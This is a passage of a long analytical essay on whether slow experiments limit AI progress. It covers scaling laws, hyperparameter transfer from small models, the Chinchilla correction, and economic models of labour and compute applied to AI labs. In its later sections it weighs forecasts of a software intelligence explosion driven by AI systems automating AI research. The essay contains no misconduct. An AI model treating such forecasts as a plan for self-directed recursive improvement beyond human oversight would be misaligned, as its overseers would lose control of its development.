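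Branwen writes that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because without faster computers there would have been so little to use it on. This seems too strong. The 1986 symmetry network needed about nine million operations, which would take a minute and a half on a machine that did 100,000 a second, and the largest scientific computers of the early 1960s were at least that fast. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, was faster than a VAX of the kind that trained NETtalk in 12 hours, but it cost millions of dollars and other scientists were queuing for it. An earlier discovery could have produced some working networks in the 1960s, but the Catch-22 would then have applied to anything larger.

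### Researchers of 2008 with today's computers

A thought experiment from online debates about this question has two parts. In the first, someone sends a modern recipe for training GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, back to 2008. The proposer thinks engineers could have had it working within a year, on specially made chips or a supercomputer built from graphics cards available at the time. In the second, researchers in 2008 receive today's computers but no recipe. The proposer expects them to need many years to reach GPT-3, because devising experiments, writing code and analysing results takes longer than waiting for runs to finish.

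The first part is just about possible. Training GPT-J took roughly 1.4 × 10²² operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, at Los Alamos, did about 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have needed five and a half months at full speed. Los Alamos had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons, the kind of use Moravec expected to come first. But this part doesn't favour either side, because a recipe records which experiments worked, and Branwen also believes that the right techniques would have made old supercomputers sufficient. He disagrees with the proposer about how people find those techniques.

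The second part is a real disagreement, and the answer depends on how long researchers spent working on an experiment compared with waiting for it. If a researcher works for h days and waits for w days, an infinitely fast computer speeds up the cycle by a factor of (h + w)/h. LeCun's 1989 network trained for three days. If preparing and analysing a run took one day, such a computer would have made the cycle four times as fast. If that work took two weeks, the cycle would have been only about 20% faster. Toy problems already ran in minutes, so faster computers would have saved almost no time on them.

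This calculation leaves out runs that nobody started because they would have taken too long. Training an 11-layer autoencoder in 1986 would have taken centuries, so no one spent any time waiting for one. A record of how researchers spent their days would therefore show little waiting, even if slow computers had ruled out the most informative experiments. The calculation also assumes that each run requires a fixed amount of human work, but a program that tries sixty random settings takes hardly more work to prepare than one that tries a single setting.

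With today's machines, researchers in 2008 could probably have discovered better starting weights for deep networks quickly. The best AI chips can do more than 100 trillion operations a second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, training the curves autoencoder would take about 13 minutes, and a random search over sixty combinations would take half a day. Starting weights at half the right scale make the error so much worse that the results of such a search would have been hard to misread.

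Other discoveries could not have been made by a program that varied numbers. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design from 2017 in which the network learns which earlier words to draw on when it predicts the next one. A search over learning rates and starting weights would never have produced that design, just as it would never have produced smooth units for Widrow. Defenders of computing power reply that AlexNet used old components, and ask what important method has ever worked without a lot of computation. Branwen suggests that the older recurrent networks would probably have matched transformers if given much more computation. If so, researchers in 2008 could have used more computing time instead of inventing the transformer, but they would still have had to believe that a huge run of an unpromising method was worth trying.

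### The missing comparison

To measure how much computer speed mattered, one would want to compare two groups with the same ideas, data and training but very different computers. The history of neural networks offers no clean example. Computers, data sets, software, benchmarks and techniques all improved between 1989 and 2012, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the success. The Catch-22 partly explains this lack of evidence, since the people with the fastest machines were using them for physics.

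Cireşan's team came closest to testing whether faster computers would have been enough, because they ran the old algorithm on a faster machine. Their result makes it likely that plain deep networks would have worked earlier with faster computers, at least for reading digits and for groups that chose their starting weights well. Widrow's experience shows that quick experiments don't reliably lead people to an idea they aren't looking for. We can't tell from history how long researchers who could run trials almost instantly would have taken to find such an idea by chance, so we don't know whether speed would have saved a few years or several decades.

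## Finding settings from small experiments

Slow runs hold researchers back much less if quick ones can answer the same questions. In 1993 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories published a way to predict the result of a long run from several short ones, using the kind of graph that Branwen could not recall from the 1990s. Researchers now choose many settings for large language models in much the same way.

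### Predicting a three-week run

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to choose between classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) when they had a very large collection of examples. Training even a few candidates on all the data could use up their computer time. Training every candidate on a small sample takes less time, but the best one on the sample may not be the best on the full collection. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for a collection of more than 15,000.

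They therefore trained each candidate on samples of several sizes and extended the trend. For a sample of l examples, they modelled the error on new images and the error on the training images as

E_test = a + b/l^α

E_train = a − b/l^α

The test error falls as the sample grows. The training error rises, because a larger sample is harder to memorise. Both approach a, the error the classifier would have with unlimited data. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates the unknowns:

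E_test + E_train = 2a

E_test − E_train = 2b/l^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line with slope −α. Suppose a network trained on 3,000 examples has a test error of 5% and a training error of 1%, and with 6,000 examples these become 4% and 2%. The sum is 6% both times, so a is 3%. The difference halves when the sample doubles, so α is 1. With 60,000 examples, the difference should be 0.2% and the test error 3.1%.

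Cortes and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a digit-reading network from LeCun's group, and on a modified version with more hidden units. Training the modified version on all 60,000 images would take three weeks. From three measurements on samples of up to 12,000 images, they predicted that its test error would be less than half that of the original. The result of the full run agreed well with the prediction. If training time grows in proportion to the data, the run on 12,000 images took about four days.

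The method predicts how more data will affect a network whose settings are already fixed. If bad starting weights had made the new network perform poorly, the extended curve would have predicted a poor result at 60,000 images. That prediction would probably have been correct, but the group would have dropped a good design.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such curves to language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When data and computation were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of weights N as

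L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A similar curve for computation has an exponent of 0.05, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that resembles the one from Bell Laboratories, with a second term for the size of the model:

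L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Once researchers have fitted the constants to small runs, they can calculate the best model size and number of tokens for a large one.

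Kaplan's team also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Shape can still be worth tuning, because by the team's own curve, making up that 3% takes about 80% more computation.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Someone still has to choose the learning rate and starting weights for the large model. Hyperparameter transfer means finding good settings on a small model and using a rule to convert them for a large one. LeCun used a simple rule of this kind in 1989, when he set the starting weights according to the number of inputs.

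Copying settings unchanged from a small network to a larger one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 units in each hidden layer. The best learning rate changed about tenfold over that range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

They explain the drift with a tiny network that has one input x, n hidden units that simply pass on their totals, and one output. Call the weight into hidden unit i u_i and the weight out of it v_i. The output is x · Σ v_i u_i. Under the usual rules, each u_i starts with a typical size of 1 and each v_i with a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the first output moderate at any width. One training step at a learning rate of 1 adds θu_i to each v_i and θv_i to each u_i, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. The output becomes

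x · (Σ v_i u_i + θ Σ u_i² + θ Σ v_i² + θ² Σ u_i v_i)

The second term causes the problem because it grows with the network's width, while the other terms stay about the same size. It is θ times a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about 256θ in a network with 256 hidden units and 8,192θ in one with 8,192.

The two layers need different learning rates, because a lower rate for the whole network would prevent the jump but would also nearly stop the first layer from learning. Each u_i already changes by only about θ/√n in each step, so the first layer of a wider network learns less per step.

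The maximal update parametrization, or μP, makes a training step have the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. In the tiny network, it starts each v_i at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, divides the learning rate for the v_i by n, and multiplies the rate for the u_i by n. The second term is then (θ/n) · n = θ, and the third is θn · n · (1/n²) = θ, so neither depends on the width n.

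Yang, Hu and their colleagues derived similar rules for every layer of a real network. A researcher searches for one master learning rate on a narrow network, then uses the rules to convert it into a rate for each layer at any width. In their image classifiers, the best master rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

### What tuning by transfer costs

The team tested the method on two well-known language models, Google's BERT-large and a smaller version of GPT-3:

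| Large model | Its weights | Weights of the small model | Cost of tuning | Loss, transferred settings | Loss, earlier settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 350 million | 13 million | about one full run | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, smaller version | 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of one full run | 1.98 | 2.03 |

For BERT, the team tried 256 random combinations of settings. By the formula for a fair trial, that is enough to keep the risk of a false rejection at 5% even if only 1.2% of combinations work. Each small run was about 220 times as fast as a full one, so if a full run took a month, a small one would take a little over three hours. When the team copied the small model's settings without rescaling them, BERT-large diverged, meaning its error grew out of control.

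The GPT-3 comparison is less well controlled. The team mistakenly used a slightly different design in its rerun with the earlier settings. The model with transferred settings also had frequent numerical failures until the team switched to more precise arithmetic.

An experiment with a translation model tests more directly whether many small runs are more useful than a few large ones. The same computing budget covered either three runs at full size or 64 runs at a fraction of the size. In two of three attempts, the full-size search ended with a model that diverged. All three searches on the small model found good settings, and their median result was almost as good as the result from the software's standard settings.

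Transferring settings from a small model to a large one is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. If the loss stopped changing just as early, nobody would need the large model. Researchers only partly understand why the settings stop changing first. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges in a restricted case, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) lists a general proof as an open problem.

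### Depth, duration and other limits

The theory behind μP covers width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers chose a learning rate on a small 12-layer image model and used it on a much deeper one. The deep model learned its training images poorly, and its test accuracy stalled midway through the run, which suggests that the steps were too large. Longer runs also need a smaller peak learning rate, even when μP accounts for width, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026).

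Researchers get around this by adding rules. *Summer-22B* (2026) found that a video model's learning rate could be tuned on a version with 30 million weights trained for 1,000 steps, then carried over to one billion weights and 100,000 steps by adjusting it by the square root of the number of steps. With batches of the same size, the small run takes about 3,300 times less computation. *Complete-muE* (2026) extends transfer to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Its settings came from a single search on an ordinary model.

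Another approach is to change the optimizer so that the best learning rate drifts less as layers are added. Wen and colleagues found that their rule of holding the size of each table of weights constant also had this effect. Between 4 and 512 layers, the best rate changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon.

Small errors in a transfer rule can cause large losses of efficiency as models grow. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares two versions of a Muon-type optimizer, one with a rule for adjusting the learning rate as the model grows and one without. The version without the rule was briefly competitive at middle sizes, but at the largest size its computing efficiency fell to 0.70 times that of the reference method, while the version with the rule rose to 1.58 times. Someone who stopped at the middle sizes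 might have concluded that the rule was hardly worth using.

### Formulas fitted to thousands of runs

Researchers can also skip the theory, find the best settings at many sizes by brute force and fit a formula to them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models and arrived at what they call Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

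For a model with one billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, this gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of weights lowers the learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises the learning rate by 24% and the batch size by 49%.

The team tested the formula at that size by training 120 models with different learning rates and batch sizes. The formula's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best of the 120. Settings from older OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek formulas each gave a loss a little under 1% above that best result, about ten times the gap.

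They also found that the loss forms a smooth bowl with a broad, flat bottom when plotted against the two settings. A researcher who starts with a bad learning rate can therefore follow the slope to a good one without getting trapped, and missing the exact optimum raises the loss only slightly. If other settings behave the same way, a fair trial would take much less compute than random search.

The study used almost a million hours of processor time, which is 114 years on one processor but about six weeks on 1,000. None of the grid runs depended on another's result, so throughput limited the project much more than turnaround time did.

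### Where the fitted formulas fail

Later tests have supported the general form of Step Law better than its numbers. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) did 935 training runs on models with at most 5 million weights, while the smallest models in the original fit had 60 million. A power law still described the best settings well, and the best batch size again depended on the data, not the size of the model. But Step Law's learning rates were typically four times too high. The models' small size may not explain the whole difference, because the team also used simple children's stories as training text and only one set of random starting conditions.

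Extrapolating to larger scales is riskier because mistakes there waste more computation. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 707 million weights and found that the best learning rate at larger scales was higher than a power law fitted to smaller ones would suggest. In one test, they predicted the learning rate using 13% of the computation a full-scale search would have needed. With that learning rate, the full run would have needed 17% more computation to reach the best loss.

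They cut this penalty to 1.2% by fitting a different quantity, the effective learning rate, which measures how far a step turns the direction of the weights, ignoring their size. Short runs of the full-size model gave the most accurate predictions of this kind. Full-length runs of smaller models were slightly less accurate for the same amount of computation.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) even contradicts Step Law on the direction of an effect. Doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by 22% in its formula but raises it by 24% in Step Law. Batch size probably explains part of the difference, since Zhou's team held it constant and Step Law increases it. The developers of Summer-22B scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If that rule applies here, the larger batches account for almost all of the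 rise in Step Law, but they don't explain why the rate falls in the other formula. The teams also changed the learning rate differently during training, which may explain the conflict.

Zhou's team then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Their fitted formula led to better models than an extended version of μP. This is evidence against relying on μP alone for long runs, although the formula might do badly with another batch size or schedule.

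### How small runs misled developers in 2020

The most expensive known mistake of this kind was about how large to make language models. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several laboratories built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per weight.

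Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. For a thousandfold increase in computation, the two rules differ by a factor of five on the best model size. The team tested their rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

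Hoffmann's team suspected that the learning-rate schedule had caused the earlier mistake, because Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the original result and correcting one thing at a time. They measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is the computation. Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73, and Hoffmann's team had found about 0.5. Porian's team got these values on two collections of text:

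| Correction | Exponent, first collection | Exponent, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of the 2020 set-up) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

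The schedule mattered little. Leaving out the last layer was an accounting error that affected small models most, because that layer does a large share of their computation. The other two important corrections concern settings.

Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan's team used 3,000 steps of warmup and batches of 524,288 tokens for nearly all their models. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 5 million weights needs 100 million tokens, or 191 steps at that batch size. Its run would have ended with the learning rate at about 6% of its peak. Small models needed extra data to get through the warmup, so the team overestimated how much data small models need and underestimated how quickly that amount grows with model size.

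So the settings suited large models and handicapped small ones, and the researchers mistook the effect for a law about scale. Correcting the mistake took little computation. Porian's team searched for better settings using about 1/2,900 of the computation that went into training Chinchilla, and they estimate that a fourteenth of that would have been enough. With the new settings they predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15%, though they knew which answer to look for. Hoffmann's team, who found the mistake, had used models with up to 16 billion weights.

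The corrected rule has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes some of the fitted constants and their margins of error, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) altered the model sizes used in the analysis in several ways and found that the main results survived sizable errors. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends because it is cheaper to use.

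### What still needs a large run

Small runs can give a good first estimate of the learning rate, the batch size, the starting weights and the split between model size and data. They are less reliable for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay. The best values for those depend on both model size and the amount of data, and *Tensor Programs V* lists them among the settings that its method can't transfer.

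Researchers also need to test stability at scale. The numerical failures in the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model appeared in the large run, after the search on the small model had finished. A trend can also break suddenly. With the usual starting weights and a low learning rate, Yang, Hu and their colleagues saw wider models do better until the width reached 2,048. The results from narrower models gave no sign that the pattern would fail there.

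New designs are harder to judge than new settings, because their advantage may grow with scale. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, the research organisation Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent network. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the same trend held for smaller runs, the two would tie at about 10¹³ operations, and someone who compared them at that scale would have no reason to switch to the transformer. Extending the trend from several small runs, as Cortes and her colleagues did, helps only if the largest run is big enough to show the difference.

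Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do, which the loss doesn't measure directly. Porian and colleagues note that most of the abilities a language model shows without further training on a task don't appear at the sizes they studied, and that predicting them from small models is an open problem. A developer who needs to know whether a new model has a particular ability may therefore have to train it at or near full size. Hoffmann's team observed that it is usually feasible to train a model of that size only once.

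## Whether experiments or ideas limit AI research now

The fifth premise is that the speed of experiments still limits AI research. Full-size runs are scarce, but that limits research only if nothing can make up for the shortage, and better ideas might. Economists have long studied a similar question about factories, where extra workers can sometimes make up for missing machines. Since 2025, several researchers have applied economists' methods to AI laboratories.

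### Researchers and compute in one formula

A common formula for combining two inputs is

output = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r]^(1/r)

In AI research, L is the amount of research labour, from people or AI systems, and K is experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to run experiments. The output is the pace of progress. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour relative to compute. If L and K both start at 1, the output also starts at 1, so later values are multiples of the starting pace.

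The exponent r determines how well one input can replace the other. If r is below 0, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one caps progress however much there is of the other. If r is above 0, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any lack of the other. At r = 0 the formula becomes L^a · K^(1 − a), which has no cap, although progress speeds up more slowly than labour grows.

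Take r = −0.2 and a = 0.5, and hold compute at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula. What remains is 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Unlimited research labour would therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast. Other values of r give very different results:

| r | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
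| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

The rows differ little in the first column and greatly in the third. The value of r therefore matters most if AI systems come to do the research and multiply the available labour by thousands or millions. Even then, progress can be capped and still be much faster than it is now. At 32 times today's pace, research that now takes a year would take 11 days.

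To interpret the top row, suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for runs to finish. If they think 100 times as fast but the runs take as long as before, a project takes 50.5% of its former time, so work goes only 1.98 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, applies it to the automation of AI research. The formula gives the same result at r = −1.

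### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) presents the argument that limited compute would prevent such an explosion, then gives his reasons for doubting it. A software intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware.

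The argument for a limit is that researchers can't work out on paper which methods will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. Once they have cut out wasteful runs, adding more researchers won't help. Easy discoveries also tend to come first, so each further advance needs more experiments, and with fixed compute, progress would eventually slow. Estimates from other industries also suggest a limit. They put r between about −1.2 and −0.15, which caps the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a cap of about six times.

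Davidson puts little trust in these estimates because many come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of only about two. That is a good reason to doubt any particular value of r, including the values near zero that he prefers.

He also notes that studies of longer periods find values of r closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, though it might take them longer, since finding the best way to work may require experiments.

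The industrial estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. With r at −0.2, the company would need about 100 times as many researchers of the original quality to get the same speedup. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' ability matters a great deal, as well as their number.

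Davidson's most interesting argument concerns what K should measure. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so better software increases both inputs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, for example those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can run only 100 of those at once, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is evidence for his view, although the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have hidden a slowdown.

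The rest of his case depends on judgement. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and optimise every piece of software. He also thinks a single way around the limit would be enough, such as better software tools built around existing models. He admits that a sceptic could accept the low cap.

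Davidson concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly slow an explosion until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. (Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.)

### A hundred million times more compute

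One reply in online debates is that experiment compute has grown about a hundred million times since 2012, and that a formula with a negative r fits this growth badly. The growth figure is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At a factor of 4.5 a year, compute grows about 70 million times in twelve years.

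The misfit appears in what laboratories spend. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most output, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose a laboratory split its research budget evenly between staff and compute in 2012, and its compute per researcher has since grown by a factor of a million. Under the formula, the ratio of compute to staff spending changes by a factor of 1,000,000^r. If r is −0.2, that factor is 0.063, so compute should now take about 6% of the budget. If r is −0.4, compute should take less than 0.5%.

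Compute has instead taken a larger share of spending while becoming far more abundant, as one would expect if it can substitute for labour. The hardware for AlexNet cost very little, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a recent leading model.

People who think compute limits AI research can answer this calculation by arguing that much more compute may not allow more useful experiments. In 2012, a researcher could test an idea on a network about as large as the best ones in the world. Today, a test on a network comparable to the best takes millions of times as many operations.

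### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure r using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount used. They examined how strongly the laboratories shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff.

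Economists measure this shift with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − r). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rises by σ%. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 when K was the raw amount of compute, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and no cap on progress. When K was instead the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models, they estimated a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the formula, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

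The same events can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as many operations per researcher. Measured in operations, σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's largest model also now needs 100 times as many operations. Each full-size experiment then costs ten times as much, and each researcher still gets the same number of them, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

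The second estimate is much weaker than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so their result, that laboratories never changed the number in response to prices, is close to what they had assumed. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed.

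The first estimate has problems too. Its headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The estimate also implies that a laboratory could in principle replace its experiments with enough thought. That is hard to reconcile with the many times respected researchers have predicted results wrongly, as Hinton did when he was certain that backpropagation would get stuck.

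Whitfill and Wu also show why the answer matters for forecasts. If labour and experiments are complements, more AI researchers can't cause runaway progress on fixed hardware unless each discovery makes the next one much easier. If discoveries did become easier that quickly, a constant number of human researchers would already produce runaway progress, which seems implausible.

Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose 2026 paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive. In a summary of that paper for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming.

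### What laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories appear to use far more compute for experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Newer estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues indicate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training of models it released, and about 90% on everything else. That is nine units of experiments for each unit of final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one unit of experiments for every three of final training. The two ratios are probably based on different definitions of research, but they differ by a factor of 27. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, give similar shares.

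When compute takes a large share of research spending, experiments are expensive and laboratories think them worth buying, but this doesn't show that experiments are the only limit. If a laboratory spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on staff, and has divided the money well, then 1% more compute raises its research effort by about 0.67% and 1% more staff raises it by about 0.33%. Doubling compute would multiply the effort by roughly 1.6 and doubling staff by roughly 1.3, so both limit the laboratory's research, compute somewhat more than staff.

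AI systems that do research make it harder to separate labour from experiments, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. The company was using compute for labour that it could have used for experiments, which makes sense only if labour was also scarce. No laboratory has published how it divides its whole budget between staff, experiments and AI researchers over several years, so outsiders can't tell how far this shift has gone.

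### Improvements that appear only at scale

Evidence besides Whitfill and Wu's data also supports the view that full-size experiments limit progress. Some new methods bring large gains only on large models, as Epoch AI found when it compared the transformer with the LSTM. Cunningham and colleagues report a broader estimate, by Hans Gundlach and others, of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. Algorithms for pretraining (a language model's main round of training) became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the leading models. After five years, they would be about 8 times as efficient at small scale and 98 times as efficient at the leading scale. A group that could run only small experiments would see a small part of the progress.

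Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000 because there is too little compute to use the better algorithm. If real progress worked like this, even a laboratory with unlimited good ideas would have to wait for larger computers.

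Gundlach's finding may instead reflect what developers chose to look for. They have expected more compute every year, so they have looked for methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that help at a fixed size, and might find many. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, because compute has grown throughout.

### Experiments on experiments

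The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive, and suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers to make it cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

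Such a survey would show which input managers feel shorter of today, but it would be of little use for estimating r. With a = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if r is −1 and by 47% if r is 0.6, and nobody can guess accurately enough to tell those apart. A hundredfold increase would multiply output by 2 if r is −1 and by 35 if r is 0.6, but no manager has experienced such an increase. An experiment with AI models as the researchers could cover that range, because a laboratory can start a hundred copies of a model more easily than it can hire a hundred people.

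Laboratories already hold much of the relevant evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal information on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had seen that evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it.

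### Choosing better experiments

If researchers can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as from ten poor ones, they may not need more compute. This skill, which people in the field call research taste, includes choosing problems worth solving, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model with good taste gets more insight from fewer runs.

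In the production formula, halving the compute a laboratory needs for each discovery has the same effect as doubling K. With r at −0.2, this raises the laboratory's cap from 32 to 64. As long as taste kept improving, the cap would keep rising even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight research tasks, including choosing training data for a language model, fine-tuning an existing model and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher" described experiments in words, and a separate AI system, the "Coder", programmed them, ran them on one graphics processor and reported the results. The Researcher was either one of 20 AI models or one of 24 human experts, and at least two experts attempted each task. Every Researcher had the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, and could use up to 40 hours of processor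 time within a 120-hour period.

The main measure was how much processor time a Researcher needed to match another's result. If the best expert reached a certain score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each task. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts' runs, and most of the difference was the experts' pay.

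This number is imprecise because it comes from only eight tasks, and a model's results often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Their second measure, the quality of the final result after all 40 hours, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching the level of a good expert, while the level they finally reach has risen at the old rate. The slower trend may be more relevant for a laboratory that wants the best possible training method and has time to look for it.

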